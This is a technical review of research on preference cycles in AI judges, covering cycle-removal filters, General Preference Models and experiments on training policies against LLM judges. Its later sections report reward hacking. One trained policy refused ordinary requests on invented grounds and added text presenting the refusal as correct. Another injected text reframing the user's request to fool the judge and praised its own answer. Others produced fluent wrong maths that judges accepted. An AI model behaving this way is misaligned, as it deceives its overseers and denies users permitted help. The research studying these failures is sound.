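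The work by Tak and colleagues that Andrews cites also suggests that models using extra reasoning are more consistent. But OLMo 3 7B, which Chawla and colleagues ran in its reasoning version, had the largest excess shortfall of the seven models on jokes, driverless-car dilemmas and city populations. It was also the smallest of the seven, which may explain the result. Reasoning probably makes recent models more consistent in general, but it is unclear whether it makes them less cyclic as judges of responses. The Cycle Incidence Rate can't settle this, because it was measured with prompts that told the judges not to reason.

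### What repeated labels can remove

Whether more labels will remove a cycle depends on what caused it. The table shows the share of cyclic triples for a noisy judge and a cyclic judge when developers ask about each pair several times and keep the majority verdict. The noisy judge has a true ranking but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The cyclic judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability two-thirds.

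| Votes per pair | Noisy judge | Coin-flipping judge | Cyclic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 25% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 25% | 50% |
| 101 | Almost 0% | 25% | Over 99% |

Repeated labelling removes the noisy judge's cycles and makes the cyclic judge's cycles nearly certain. If the judge cannot tell the responses apart, repetition does not change how often cycles appear, although soft labels would show win rates close to 50%. Labelling the same triples repeatedly and checking whether cycles become rarer or more common would therefore distinguish the explanations better than any single cycle rate.

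Asking a judge the same question again helps only if its errors vary from one call to the next. Xu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. At that setting, a judge gives nearly the same answer each time it reads the same prompt. An error that looks random across many pairs of responses may therefore recur each time the judge sees the same pair in the same prompt. Swapping the order of the responses, rewording the prompt or using another judge might remove it.

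A policy may still be unable to use a fixed cycle. If the cycle depends on the exact wording of three responses, the policy would have to reproduce them, and a small change could break the loop. A cycle among types of response would be more useful. A judge might prefer brief answers to detailed ones, detailed answers to cautious ones, and cautious answers to brief ones. The same loop would appear on thousands of prompts, and a policy rewarded by pairwise verdicts could learn it. The Cycle Incidence Rate does not distinguish these cases because it records only whether a prompt's verdicts contain a cycle, not which types of response form it.

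## Experiments that train on cyclic labels or remove the cycles first

A judge's cycle rate doesn't show how cycles affect a model trained on its labels. To test whether cycles harm training, some researchers have removed them from the labels and compared the results with training on the full set. Others have deliberately built cycles into the labels and tested which models can learn them.

### How to remove a cycle

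Boyin Liu and colleagues, who found cycles on 5% to 8% of prompts, also designed a filter that removes them, which they call Topological Consensus Rewards. It works while the policy is training. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and the filter turns the judge's verdicts into scores:

1. The judge compares every pair. Each verdict becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a tie leaves no arrow.
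2. A sorting rule puts the responses in order. It moves any response without a loss to the front and any response without a win to the back, then repeats this with the rest. If every remaining response has both a win and a loss, the rule takes the one with the most wins minus losses and places it next from the front.
3. The filter deletes every arrow that runs from a later response to an earlier one.
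4. Each response's score is its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows.

The training program then subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

Suppose the true order of four responses is A, B, C, D, and the judge's only mistake is to prefer D to A. A and B each have two wins and one loss, and C and D each have one win and two losses. No response is unbeaten or winless, so the sorting rule must choose between A and B. If it takes A first, the other three are sorted correctly. The filter then deletes only the wrong preference, leaving A, B, C and D with scores of +2, +1, −1 and −2. If it takes B first, the filter deletes A's correct win over B, and A, C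 and D still form a cycle, which needs another tie-break.

When a group's three responses form a cycle, each has one win and one loss, so their order depends entirely on the tie-break. Without the filter, all three scores are zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy. With the filter, the scores are +1, 0 and −1, so the prompt can train the policy toward an arbitrary order. Boyin Liu and colleagues note that their analysis needs at least four responses per group, and preferably eight or more.

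If a group has no cycle, the filter deletes nothing. Wins minus losses is then the ordinary win rate on a different scale (counting a tie as half a win), and dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. The filter therefore changes training only on prompts where the responses form a cycle. With the judge and judging prompt from the main experiment, 6.7% of prompts had a cycle on a test set with four responses each. The share during training could be higher, because responses from one policy tend to be close in quality and larger groups contain more cycles.

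### What the trained policies gained

In the main experiment, Boyin Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba, on 1,000 real user prompts, with the larger Qwen3-32B as judge. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the trained models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, where GPT-4.1 compared their answers with a baseline model's. The table gives average win rates and standard deviations across seeds.

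| Reward during training | Cycles in the verdicts | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | n/a | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Score from 1 to 10 for each response | Impossible | 48.4 ± 0.9 |
| One ranking of the whole group | Impossible | 49.4 ± 1.2 |
| Win rate | Left in | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Elo rating | Left in | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| Least-squares score (HodgeRank) | Left in | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Wins minus losses, random deletions | Removed | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
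| Wins minus losses, filtered as above | Removed | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Training with the filter clearly improved on the untrained model. It beat Elo ratings by only 0.9 points, and with five runs each, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time. It beat plain win rates by 1.3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

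Two other benchmarks give stronger evidence. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a conversation test with a ten-point scale, the filtered reward scored 8.06 ± 0.10 and the win-rate reward 7.58 ± 0.11. On WritingBench the scores were 8.56 ± 0.05 and 8.44 ± 0.04. In a second set of runs, with the smaller Qwen3-8B and a related training method, the filtered reward again scored higher on MT-Bench (7.46 against 6.89), but it led by only 0.6 points on Arena-Hard and was marginally behind on WritingBench. The filter therefore probably helps on some tasks.

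Whether it helps because the cycles are gone is much less clear. Scoring responses one at a time and ranking a whole group at once can never produce a cycle, yet the rewards from these two methods gave the lowest Arena-Hard scores among the trained policies. Deleting random verdicts until no cycles remained gave the same score as leaving the cycles in. Random deletion also removes correct verdicts, which could hide a benefit, but on this evidence the absence of cycles is not enough to improve a policy.

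The HodgeRank result is also revealing. This method finds the scores that best fit the verdicts by least squares. When the judge has compared every pair of G responses, the solution is simply

score = (wins − losses) / G.

HodgeRank came within 0.4 points of the filter without deleting any verdicts, so every cycle stayed in the data. After GRPO's rescaling, its scores match the win rate with ties counted as half a win, yet it did 0.9 points better than the win-rate reward. That gap is as large as the one between the filter and Elo. Either the treatment of ties matters or chance can produce a difference this large.

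Boyin Liu and colleagues also tried reversing a random verdict in each cycle instead of deleting it, and the score fell to 51.0. They take this as support for their view that cycles come from random uncertainty rather than firmly held wrong preferences. The support is weak because a randomly chosen verdict in a cycle will often be correct, and reversing a correct verdict would do harm under either explanation.

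GPT-4.1 also scored the MT-Bench answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored those on WritingBench. Testing with models other than the training judge, Qwen3-32B, is a sensible precaution, because a policy that had only learned that judge's quirks would gain less under a different one. But all three are language models, and if they all tend to give longer answers higher scores, for example, a policy could raise its scores by writing more.

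### Fewer cycles, or fewer forced choices

In one comparison from the same study, the cycle rate changes a good deal. The researchers measured the cycle rates of four judge prompts and trained policies with each. The table compares the cautious prompt, which favours ties, with one of the prompts that ask for a clear winner, because both list the same criteria in the same order.

| | Clear winner | Tie if in doubt |
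|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a cycle | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Agreement with human choices | 82.0% | 76.8% |
| Arena-Hard, win-rate reward | 50.2 ± 1.1 | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Arena-Hard, Elo reward | 50.6 ± 1.0 | 52.0 ± 0.7 |
| Arena-Hard, filtered reward | 51.4 ± 1.1 | 52.4 ± 0.8 |

The cautious judge produced fewer cycles and better policies, even though it agreed with people less often. Most of the improvement must come from something other than the drop in cycles. The filter removes cycles under either prompt, yet the policies trained with it still improved by 1.0 point, compared with 1.4 for the other two rewards. The most likely explanation is that a cautious judge stops guessing on close pairs, and some of those guesses would have been wrong without creating a cycle.

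The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret. According to a caption in the paper, the accuracy figures exclude ties, but the printed procedure counts a comparison as correct only if the judge picks the human-chosen response, which makes every tie a miss. If ties count as misses, the cautious judge may have made fewer wrong choices even though its agreement fell.

Across all four prompts, the cycle rate and the accuracy have a correlation of 0.98, so the policies' scores cannot be used to separate their effects. This comparison also casts some doubt on the headline figure. Boyin Liu and colleagues attribute the main results to a prompt with five weighted criteria, but here the filtered reward scores 51.8 with that prompt and 52.9 with a shorter one. With the weighted criteria, the filtered reward leads Elo by 0.8 points, about the same as before.

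### Filtering the labels that train a judge

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed cycles at an earlier stage, from the data used to train judges rather than policies. They trained some judges on another model's verdicts and others on the same verdicts without those that made the preferences non-transitive.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025, preprint) had Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, compare answers by 14 language models to questions from AlpacaEval and judge each pair in both orders. They recorded a win if the two verdicts agreed and a tie otherwise. They then looked for sets of answers in which a chain of wins and ties leads from each answer to every other. Within each set, they ranked the answers by their number of wins and ties. They kept only the original verdicts that agreed with this ranking, about 80% of the data.

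The researchers trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the full and the filtered data, and tested them on answers from seven other models. After training on the full data, 64.28% of answers belonged to a tangle, compared with 50.50% after training on the filtered data. The published abstract reports this improvement of 13.8 percentage points as "13.8%".

These rates are far higher than the cycle rates for AI judges because the measure is so sensitive that one tie can put many answers in a tangle, even when there is no true cycle. If a judge ranks seven answers perfectly but changes its verdict on the best and the worst when their order changes, that pair counts as a tie. The tie links the worst answer back to the best, so all seven answers belong to one tangle and the rate is 100%.

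Yu and colleagues also had people check the data, and these annotators agreed with one another on 34.4% of the discarded data and 52.6% of the retained data. The model's verdicts matched the human ones on 51.2% of the discarded data and 80.6% of the retained data. So the filter finds unreliable verdicts, many of them on pairs that people also find hard to judge.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of cycles, because the filter also made the labels more accurate and less dependent on position. By the same figures, discarding a fifth of the data raised the labels' agreement with people from about 75% to 81%, if the human check was representative. The filter also removed much of the evidence of position bias. When the model preferred whichever answer came first, its two verdicts on that pair contradicted each other, so at most one could agree with the new order.

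The gain in consistency also barely improved accuracy. Yu and colleagues report in the preprint that agreement with human evaluators rose by just 0.6%. A policy trained with the more consistent judge might still learn nearly the same mistakes.

Cleaning preference data can improve policies even when the method doesn't look for cycles. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 such methods. The most successful dropped a label if more than half of six public reward models disagreed with it. Yeh and Li used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on the remaining data and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The average score rose on all four data sets, for example from 6.32 to 8.48 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of comparisons about safety. When they reversed the disputed labels instead of dropping them, the score on that data set fell to 3.18. A fair test of cycle removal would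 therefore need a control that drops just as many wrong labels without breaking any cycles.

### A model that can represent a cycle

Instead of removing cycles, developers can replace the scalar reward model with one that is able to represent them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single reward. In the simplest version there are two numbers, so each response is a point on a plane. If A is at (a₁, a₂) and B is at (b₁, b₂), the log-odds that A beats B are

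s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B changes only the sign of the log-odds, so the two win probabilities always add up to one. The log-odds equal the product of the two points' distances from the origin, times the sine of the angle from A to B, so A beats B whenever B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A.

A, B and C form a cycle if they sit at equal distances from the origin, 120 degrees apart, so that each beats the next around the circle. At a distance of 0.895, the log-odds are 0.8 × 0.866 = 0.693, which reproduces the cycle in which each response beats the next two times in three. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where every response has the same second number, c, and the formula becomes c(a₁ − b₁), an ordinary difference in rewards.

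Larger versions use several planes and add up their log-odds, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough planes the model can reproduce any set of win probabilities strictly between zero and one. The model also needs less compute than a judge that reads two responses at a time, because it processes each response once rather than processing every pair.

To test the model, they built cycles from UltraFeedback, a data set in which an AI model rated responses for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions. They did this by comparing different pairs of responses on different criteria. For example, A might be rated higher than B for honesty, B higher than C for helpfulness, and C higher than A for honesty. Four data sets built this way had 216 to 363 examples each.

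The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the test comparisons correctly in all four. Bradley–Terry reward models scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, or 66.7%. Three of the four Bradley–Terry models came close to that limit, although Zhang and colleagues compare the results to random guessing.

A perfect score also doesn't show that the model can predict cycles on new prompts. The test comparisons differed from the training comparisons but came from the same data, so the score measures how well the model fits known examples. Every example was chosen because it contained a cycle. A real judge rarely produces cycles, and nothing suggests that it changes criteria from pair to pair in this orderly way.

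### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that the two-number version cannot represent one of the simplest mixtures of a ranking and a cycle, in which A, B and C form a cycle and a fourth response, D, beats all three. A, B and C must spread around the origin to form a cycle, so they cannot all lie within the half-circle anticlockwise from D, where they would have to be for D to beat them.

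Their own model adds a scalar reward:

s(A, B) = [r(A) − r(B)] + cyclic term,

where the cyclic term has the same form as the General Preference Model. D can now win through a high reward while the cyclic term handles the other three. This resembles the split that Xing makes between scores and a remainder that runs in loops, except that training fits both parts together.

Huang and colleagues also claim that a larger General Preference Model, with any fixed number of planes, must fail on some cycles that have a dominant response, but their proof assumes that the cycle's responses sit at the same angles in every plane. Under that assumption, the dominant response, D, cannot beat every response in the cycle. If the model instead puts the whole cycle in one plane, D can beat those responses using another, as their own two-plane construction shows. The separate reward may make such patterns easier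 to learn, but the proof does not show that it makes new patterns possible.

They tested this on UltraFeedback, with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat the others on every criterion. Accuracy rose from about 50% to about 75% as the models learned to recognise the dominant response, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. Getting the dominant response's three comparisons right and guessing the three in the cycle would give an expected accuracy of 75%. The combined model reached about 75% faster than a General Preference Model with two planes, and its final accuracy was higher. The version with one plane failed to learn the cycle.

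On data without built-in cycles the differences were small. Huang and colleagues trained all three types of model on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of several responses:

| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, one plane | 55.3% | 70.1% |
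| General Preference Model, two planes | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Reward plus cyclic term, one plane | 57.6% | 71.0% |

Zhang and colleagues earlier found a larger advantage for the General Preference Model on the original RewardBench. With Gemma 2B, it averaged up to 82.3%, against 74.9% for Bradley–Terry, but with Llama 3.1 8B the gap shrank to 1.3 points. Neither benchmark tests for cycles, and a scalar reward could in principle pass every item that has one correct answer. The larger gap with Gemma 2B may simply be because using several numbers per response makes a small model easier to train.

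The split between ranking and cycle is also imperfect in practice. The cyclic term contains no ranking information only if the responses' points average to the origin. In one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues concede that the cyclic term may have captured some of the ranking.

### What happened to policies trained on these models

Zhang and colleagues used their preference models to train Llama 3 8B over three rounds. In each round the policy wrote several responses per prompt, the preference model compared them, and training favoured the winners. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the final policy's answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2.0. The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers. The table shows two versions of the training method, one using win probabilities ("SPPO") and one using log-odds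 ("GPO").

| Preference model and method | Win rate, Bradley–Terry → General | Length-controlled, Bradley–Terry → General | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1 → 45.6 | 40.0 → 36.1 | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2 → 48.3 | 42.2 → 37.7 | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9 → 41.6 | 42.6 → 39.5 | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6 → 41.5 | 40.4 → 39.0 | 65% |

In all four comparisons, the General Preference Model raised the plain win rate but lowered the length-controlled win rate. Policies trained with it wrote longer answers, which explains much of the apparent gain. This looks more like ordinary reward hacking than a benefit from modelling preferences more faithfully.

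The combined model did better on this point. With preference models built on Gemma 2B, Huang and colleagues report that their policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On Arena-Hard, their policy won 46.8% of comparisons, compared with 40.9% for the policy trained with Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for the one trained with the General Preference Model.

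The training schedule suggests that the improvement did not come from the cyclic term. In round t, Huang and colleagues multiplied the reward difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t. The first round therefore doubled the reward difference and ignored the cyclic term. In the third round, the weights were 1.58 and 0.42. When they gave both parts full weight throughout, the length-controlled win rate was 1.75 points lower.

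The best policy thus came from training that played down the cycles and exaggerated the ranking. Exaggerating the ranking also makes every preference more decisive, which may have helped by itself. One could measure the cyclic term's contribution by training policies on the same preference model with that term set to zero and the reward scale unchanged.

### Equal accuracy, with and without a cycle

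None of these experiments varies the cycle rate while holding the labels' accuracy fixed. Adding more errors would not isolate the effect of cycles, because it also lowers accuracy. Matching the number of errors would not be enough either, because mistaking the worst response for the best is more serious than swapping two neighbours in the ranking.

It is possible to match both. Suppose the true order is again A, B, C, D. Each set of labels below has four correct verdicts and two errors, one between neighbours and one between responses two places apart.

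| Wrong verdicts | Cycle | Wins minus losses for A, B, C, D | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | +3, +1, −1, −3 | 1.00 |
| C over A, D over C | Yes | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0.89 |
| C over A, B over A | No | −1, +3, +1, −3 | 0.40 |

The labels with a cycle give the better reward because they keep both A and B above C and D, though they fail to separate A from B. The labels without a cycle form a consistent ranking, but it puts the best response third.

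This follows from a general property of complete comparisons. In the sum of each response's score times its true quality, each correct verdict adds the difference in quality between the two responses, and each wrong verdict subtracts it. Matched errors therefore always give the same total, which is 8 for both sets of labels here if the responses are evenly spaced in quality. Cycles affect only how far the scores spread out, since each cyclic triple lowers the sum of the squared scores by 8. That sum is 20 for the labels without a cycle and 4 for the labels with a cycle, which contain two cyclic triples (A, B, C and A, D, C).

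GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, so when two sets of labels have the same total, the one with the smaller spread pushes the policy more strongly towards better responses. Removing the cycle can undo this advantage. If Boyin Liu and colleagues' filter breaks the tie between A and B in A's favour, the scores become +2, +1, −2 and −1, and their correlation with quality falls from 0.89 to 0.85.

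The calculation covers one update on one prompt. If the same cycle recurred across many prompts, repeated updates could still move the policy around it, as in the self-play example. Benchmarks that compare each policy with a fixed baseline would not reveal this, so researchers would also have to check whether later checkpoints of a run lose to earlier ones in direct comparisons.

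## What policies exploit when they are trained against AI judges

Researchers who train policies against AI judges often find reward hacking. In the exploits they describe, the policy learns to produce a kind of output that the judge overrates regardless of what it is compared with, so the exploits do not rely on preference cycles. Policies also exploit judges that score one response at a time, whose scores cannot form a cycle.

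### A training judge and a gold standard

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Yixin Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest of these experiments. Its gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these labels to fine-tune smaller judges, built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each small judge then supplied the reward while policies trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the gold standard scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts, but these scores were not used as rewards. If a policy exploited errors peculiar to its training judge, its reward would rise while its gold-standard score fell.

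Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. The others, called reasoning judges, had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and wrote out their own before giving a score.

All the policies trained on non-reasoning judges eventually hacked them. Most reached the maximum reward of 9, but their gold-standard scores peaked and then fell. With larger judges, these scores generally peaked higher and fell later. Policies still hacked the largest judge when the researchers penalized them for moving away from the reference policy, at four penalty strengths, and when, separately, the judge was given a checklist for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b.

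A judge's agreement with the gold standard before training did not predict whether policies trained on that judge would lose gold-standard score. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9. But policies trained on the 14B judge lost gold-standard score, while those trained on the 4B judge kept gaining it.

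That gain was misleading. It came slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies had discovered a new strategy. The researchers read 100 outputs from one policy, trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests on invented grounds and added text that presented the refusal as correct. The gold standard gave these outputs high scores, even though its instructions already included penalising outputs written to win a high score. Rewriting those instructions to target this behaviour did not help.

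The gold standard can therefore detect errors that only the training judge makes, but not errors that both judges share. The reasoning judges may have learned such errors from the reasoning they imitated. When Yixin Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, the policies trained against those judges again gained reward while losing gold-standard score.

### Fooling a third judge

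The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with baseline answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and from o3-mini for hard prompts. The benchmark reports scores with and without an adjustment for style, such as length and formatting. The table shows two hacked policies, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, alongside OpenAI's much stronger o3.

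| Model | Creative writing, adjusted | Creative writing, unadjusted | Hard prompts, adjusted | Hard prompts, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 85.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| Policy trained on a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| o3 | 92.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% | 80.8% |

The pairwise judge compared every pair of responses in a group, and each response's reward was the share of the others that it beat. The policy learned to add text that changed the judge's understanding of the user's request, so that the other answer seemed to fall short. GPT-4.1 tended to accept the requirements in this text as if the user had written them. The policy also learned to praise its own answer.

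The pointwise-trained policy did much worse on hard prompts, which include software and maths problems. Policies that started from Qwen models did not match its Arena-Hard performance, so a policy's exploits depend partly on what its starting model already tends to write.

### Hacking without a cycle

The pointwise results show that a policy can exploit a judge without any preference cycle. The clearest cases involve the non-reasoning judges, whose reward was a probability-weighted average score, as in direct RLAIF. This score ranked all responses in a single order with no cycles.

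Reasoning judges are slightly less clear, because they write different reasoning on each call and their scores vary. Random scores can produce cyclic win rates even when the average scores are in order. Suppose a judge gives the following scores:

- A always gets 5.
- B gets 6 in 60% of calls and 1 in the rest.
- C gets 4 in 60% of calls and 7 in the rest.

B then outscores A 60% of the time, A outscores C 60% of the time, and C outscores B 64% of the time. The average scores still form a ranking, with 5.2 for C, 5 for A and 4 for B, so a policy that maximises its average score would choose C. Some of the cycle could still affect training under GRPO, because it rescales the scores within each group. With only two responses in a group, the rescaled reward would depend only on which one scored higher. Policies hacked all of the non-reasoning judges, which avoid this complication.

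Answers to maths problems can be checked independently of the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school maths. The judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the solution was right. The table gives results for the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters, before training and after 150 steps.

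| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Across twelve pairings of policy and judge, no policy's average accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. Wang also trained both policies by rewarding correct answers. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points, so its flat accuracy in the main experiment was due to the judges. The smaller one gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. A better reward might not have improved it in so short a run, but the steep falls in accuracy under the weakest judges did not occur when the reward was correct.

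The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake. In one, every step is right except the final addition. A policy trained against these judges doesn't need an unusual trick to exploit them, because they already accepted some wrong answers before training began.

Wang also tested the idea that hacking gets worse as the judge's advantage over the policy shrinks. In one planned comparison, the 3B judge had a larger advantage over its 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over its 1.5B policy. Contrary to the idea, the 3B judge was hacked faster. After about 26 steps, it was accepting half of the wrong answers that it would have rejected at the start, while the 7B judge took about 90 steps to reach that point.

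Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were hacked less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the twelve pairings. This ability predicted the extent of hacking better than the judge's size did, but twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Size alone did not determine the extent of hacking, since three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 37%, 67% and 85% of the wrong answers they would have rejected at first.

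### A universal winner or a cycle

A policy could exploit either of two weaknesses in a pairwise judge. One is a universal winner, an output that beats almost everything else. It is a Condorcet winner under the judge, so training has a clear target, and a policy that always produces it is hard to beat, even though the output may be worthless. The other is a cycle, in which every type of output loses to some other type, so the policy can keep changing without getting better.

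Cyclic verdicts and outputs that beat every other response in their group need different remedies. Removing the cycles would not lower the reward of such an output, because a response that never loses cannot belong to a cycle.

The pairwise-trained policy looks like a universal winner. It beat both Arena-Hard baselines more than 95% of the time before the adjustment for style, and Yixin Liu and colleagues report that it also did well against GPT-4o under their gold standard. The way it won also suggests this, because changing how the judge interprets the task should work against most honest answers, whatever they contain.

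The high win rate also limits how strong a cycle through the baseline could be. In such a cycle, the policy beats the baseline, the baseline beats some rival, and the rival beats the policy. If the judge is transitive on every prompt, these three win rates can add up to at most 200%, as with any mixture of rankings. If we read the creative-writing score of 99.2% as the policy's win rate over the baseline, the other two rates add up to at most 100.8%. Both must be above 50% to form a cycle, so neither can exceed 50.8%.

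The judge's preferences may be cyclic on some prompts, which loosens the limit. If they are cyclic on 3% of prompts, the two rates can add up to 103.8%, and each must stay below 53.8%. Any cycle through the baseline would still be weak on those two sides, with win rates only slightly above 50%. The same calculation allows win rates of up to 67.4% for the pointwise-trained policy, which has a score of 85.6%.

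This limit does not apply to a cycle that leaves out the baseline. Three tricks could each beat honest answers 95% of the time and also beat one another in a loop. The Arena-Hard results could not show such a loop, because the benchmark compares every model with the same baseline. Even if one existed, most of the harm would come from the tricks themselves, since the policy would be giving bad answers at every point in the loop.

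A universal winner is also likely to spread faster than a policy can travel round a cycle. In the simple model of self-play, each response's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its win rate minus one half. An output that beats every other response 90% of the time gains log-odds at a constant rate of 0.4. If it starts as one response in 10,000, it makes up half of the policy's output after

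ln(9,999) / 0.4 ≈ 23 units of time.

In a cycle where each response beats the next one two-thirds of the time, a small rotation around the even mixture takes about 65 units of time, and larger ones take longer. The trick would dominate after about a third of a rotation, assuming the policy already produces it occasionally, which it may not.

### Which error a policy exploits first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether researchers can predict a policy's first exploit before training. They trained a 1.5B-parameter policy on maths problems, using judges that accepted or rejected each answer after comparing it with the correct one. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, including stray symbols and bare claims to be correct.

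The original policy almost never wrote these answers, producing them in 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on examples that included them at chosen rates. For each kind of answer, they calculated its exposure, the number of rewards it should earn in a training step of 256 responses:

exposure = 256 × (how often the policy writes it) × (how often the judge accepts it).

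Suppose 2% of the policy's responses are one kind of worthless answer, and the judge accepts 61% of them, giving an exposure of 3.1. A second kind makes up only 1% of responses, but the judge accepts 90% of them, giving an exposure of 2.3. The first kind should spread sooner, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the second.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the answer with the highest exposure spread first. The answer that the judge accepted most often spread first in 6 of them, and the answer that the policy wrote most often did so in 2. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. These were right in all six runs with only two kinds of seeded answer, and in three of the four runs in which the researchers had blocked one kind.

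The judge's ordinary accuracy was again a poor guide to how often policies would exploit it. One judge was right on 97.9% of the policy's own answers, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but a policy exploited it in only one of three runs.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, and GRPO's rescaling helps to explain why. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response gets an advantage of

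√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

An accepted response gets an advantage of 2.5 when the judge accepts only one response in eight, and 0.5 when it accepts six. Correct answers are rare on hard problems, so training reinforces a worthless answer more strongly there if the judge accepts it.

These results come from one small policy, and in most runs the worthless answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers also chose which kinds of answer to look for. The experiment is good evidence about which of several available exploits will spread first, but weaker evidence about how often exploitation arises naturally.

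In six runs, a second kind of worthless answer spread after the first. The judge accepted the second more often than the first in every case, so these changes are not evidence of a cycle. Once one exploit fills most of a group, only an answer with a higher acceptance rate can gain on it. Acceptance rates are single numbers, so a sequence of such changes can only move towards the most accepted answer that the policy still produces. With a cyclic judge, exploits that had died out could come back.

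### When win rates protect a policy

Pairwise comparison makes cycles possible, but it can also reduce reward hacking. In *Pref-GRPO*, Yibin Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev with pointwise scores as the reward, and the scores kept rising while the images got worse. One reward model, UnifiedReward, led to unnaturally dark images. Another led to oversaturated colours, and image quality began to collapse after about 160 steps.

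The researchers then had a pairwise model compare the eight images in each group and rewarded each image with the share of comparisons it won. This largely removed both problems. The resulting image model also scored 69.5 on their own test of how well images match their prompts, compared with 63.6 for the one trained on UnifiedReward's scores.

Because the pairwise model was a different judge, Yibin Wang and colleagues ran a control that used the UnifiedReward scores only to decide which image won each comparison, then trained on the resulting win rates. The drift towards dark images became much weaker, although the test score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. Win rates calculated from scores cannot contain a cycle, so the control shows that relative rewards can help but not whether cycles matter.

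The researchers' explanation is that similar images get nearly equal scores, and GRPO then inflates the tiny differences by dividing them by their standard deviation. But GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation, and in a win rate, a lead of a thousandth of a point counts as much as a lead of a whole point.

A more likely explanation is that win rates limit the effect of extreme scores. If seven images have almost the same score and the eighth is far ahead, rescaling the scores gives the eighth an advantage of about 2.5. With win rates and no ties, the best image always gets about 1.4. Training on win rates would therefore reinforce a rare output with an extreme score less strongly. But a judge that consistently ranks darker images higher would still reward them, so win rates might only slow the drift.

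Yibin Wang and colleagues also reversed each pairwise verdict with a probability of 10%. If the original verdicts were transitive, this would make 9% of triples cyclic, or about 5 of the 56 triples in each group of eight. The test score fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the 63.6 from training on pointwise scores, so training can evidently tolerate many random cycles. A policy can gain little from exploiting these cycles because they differ from group to group. The small loss may come from the wrong verdicts rather than the cycles.

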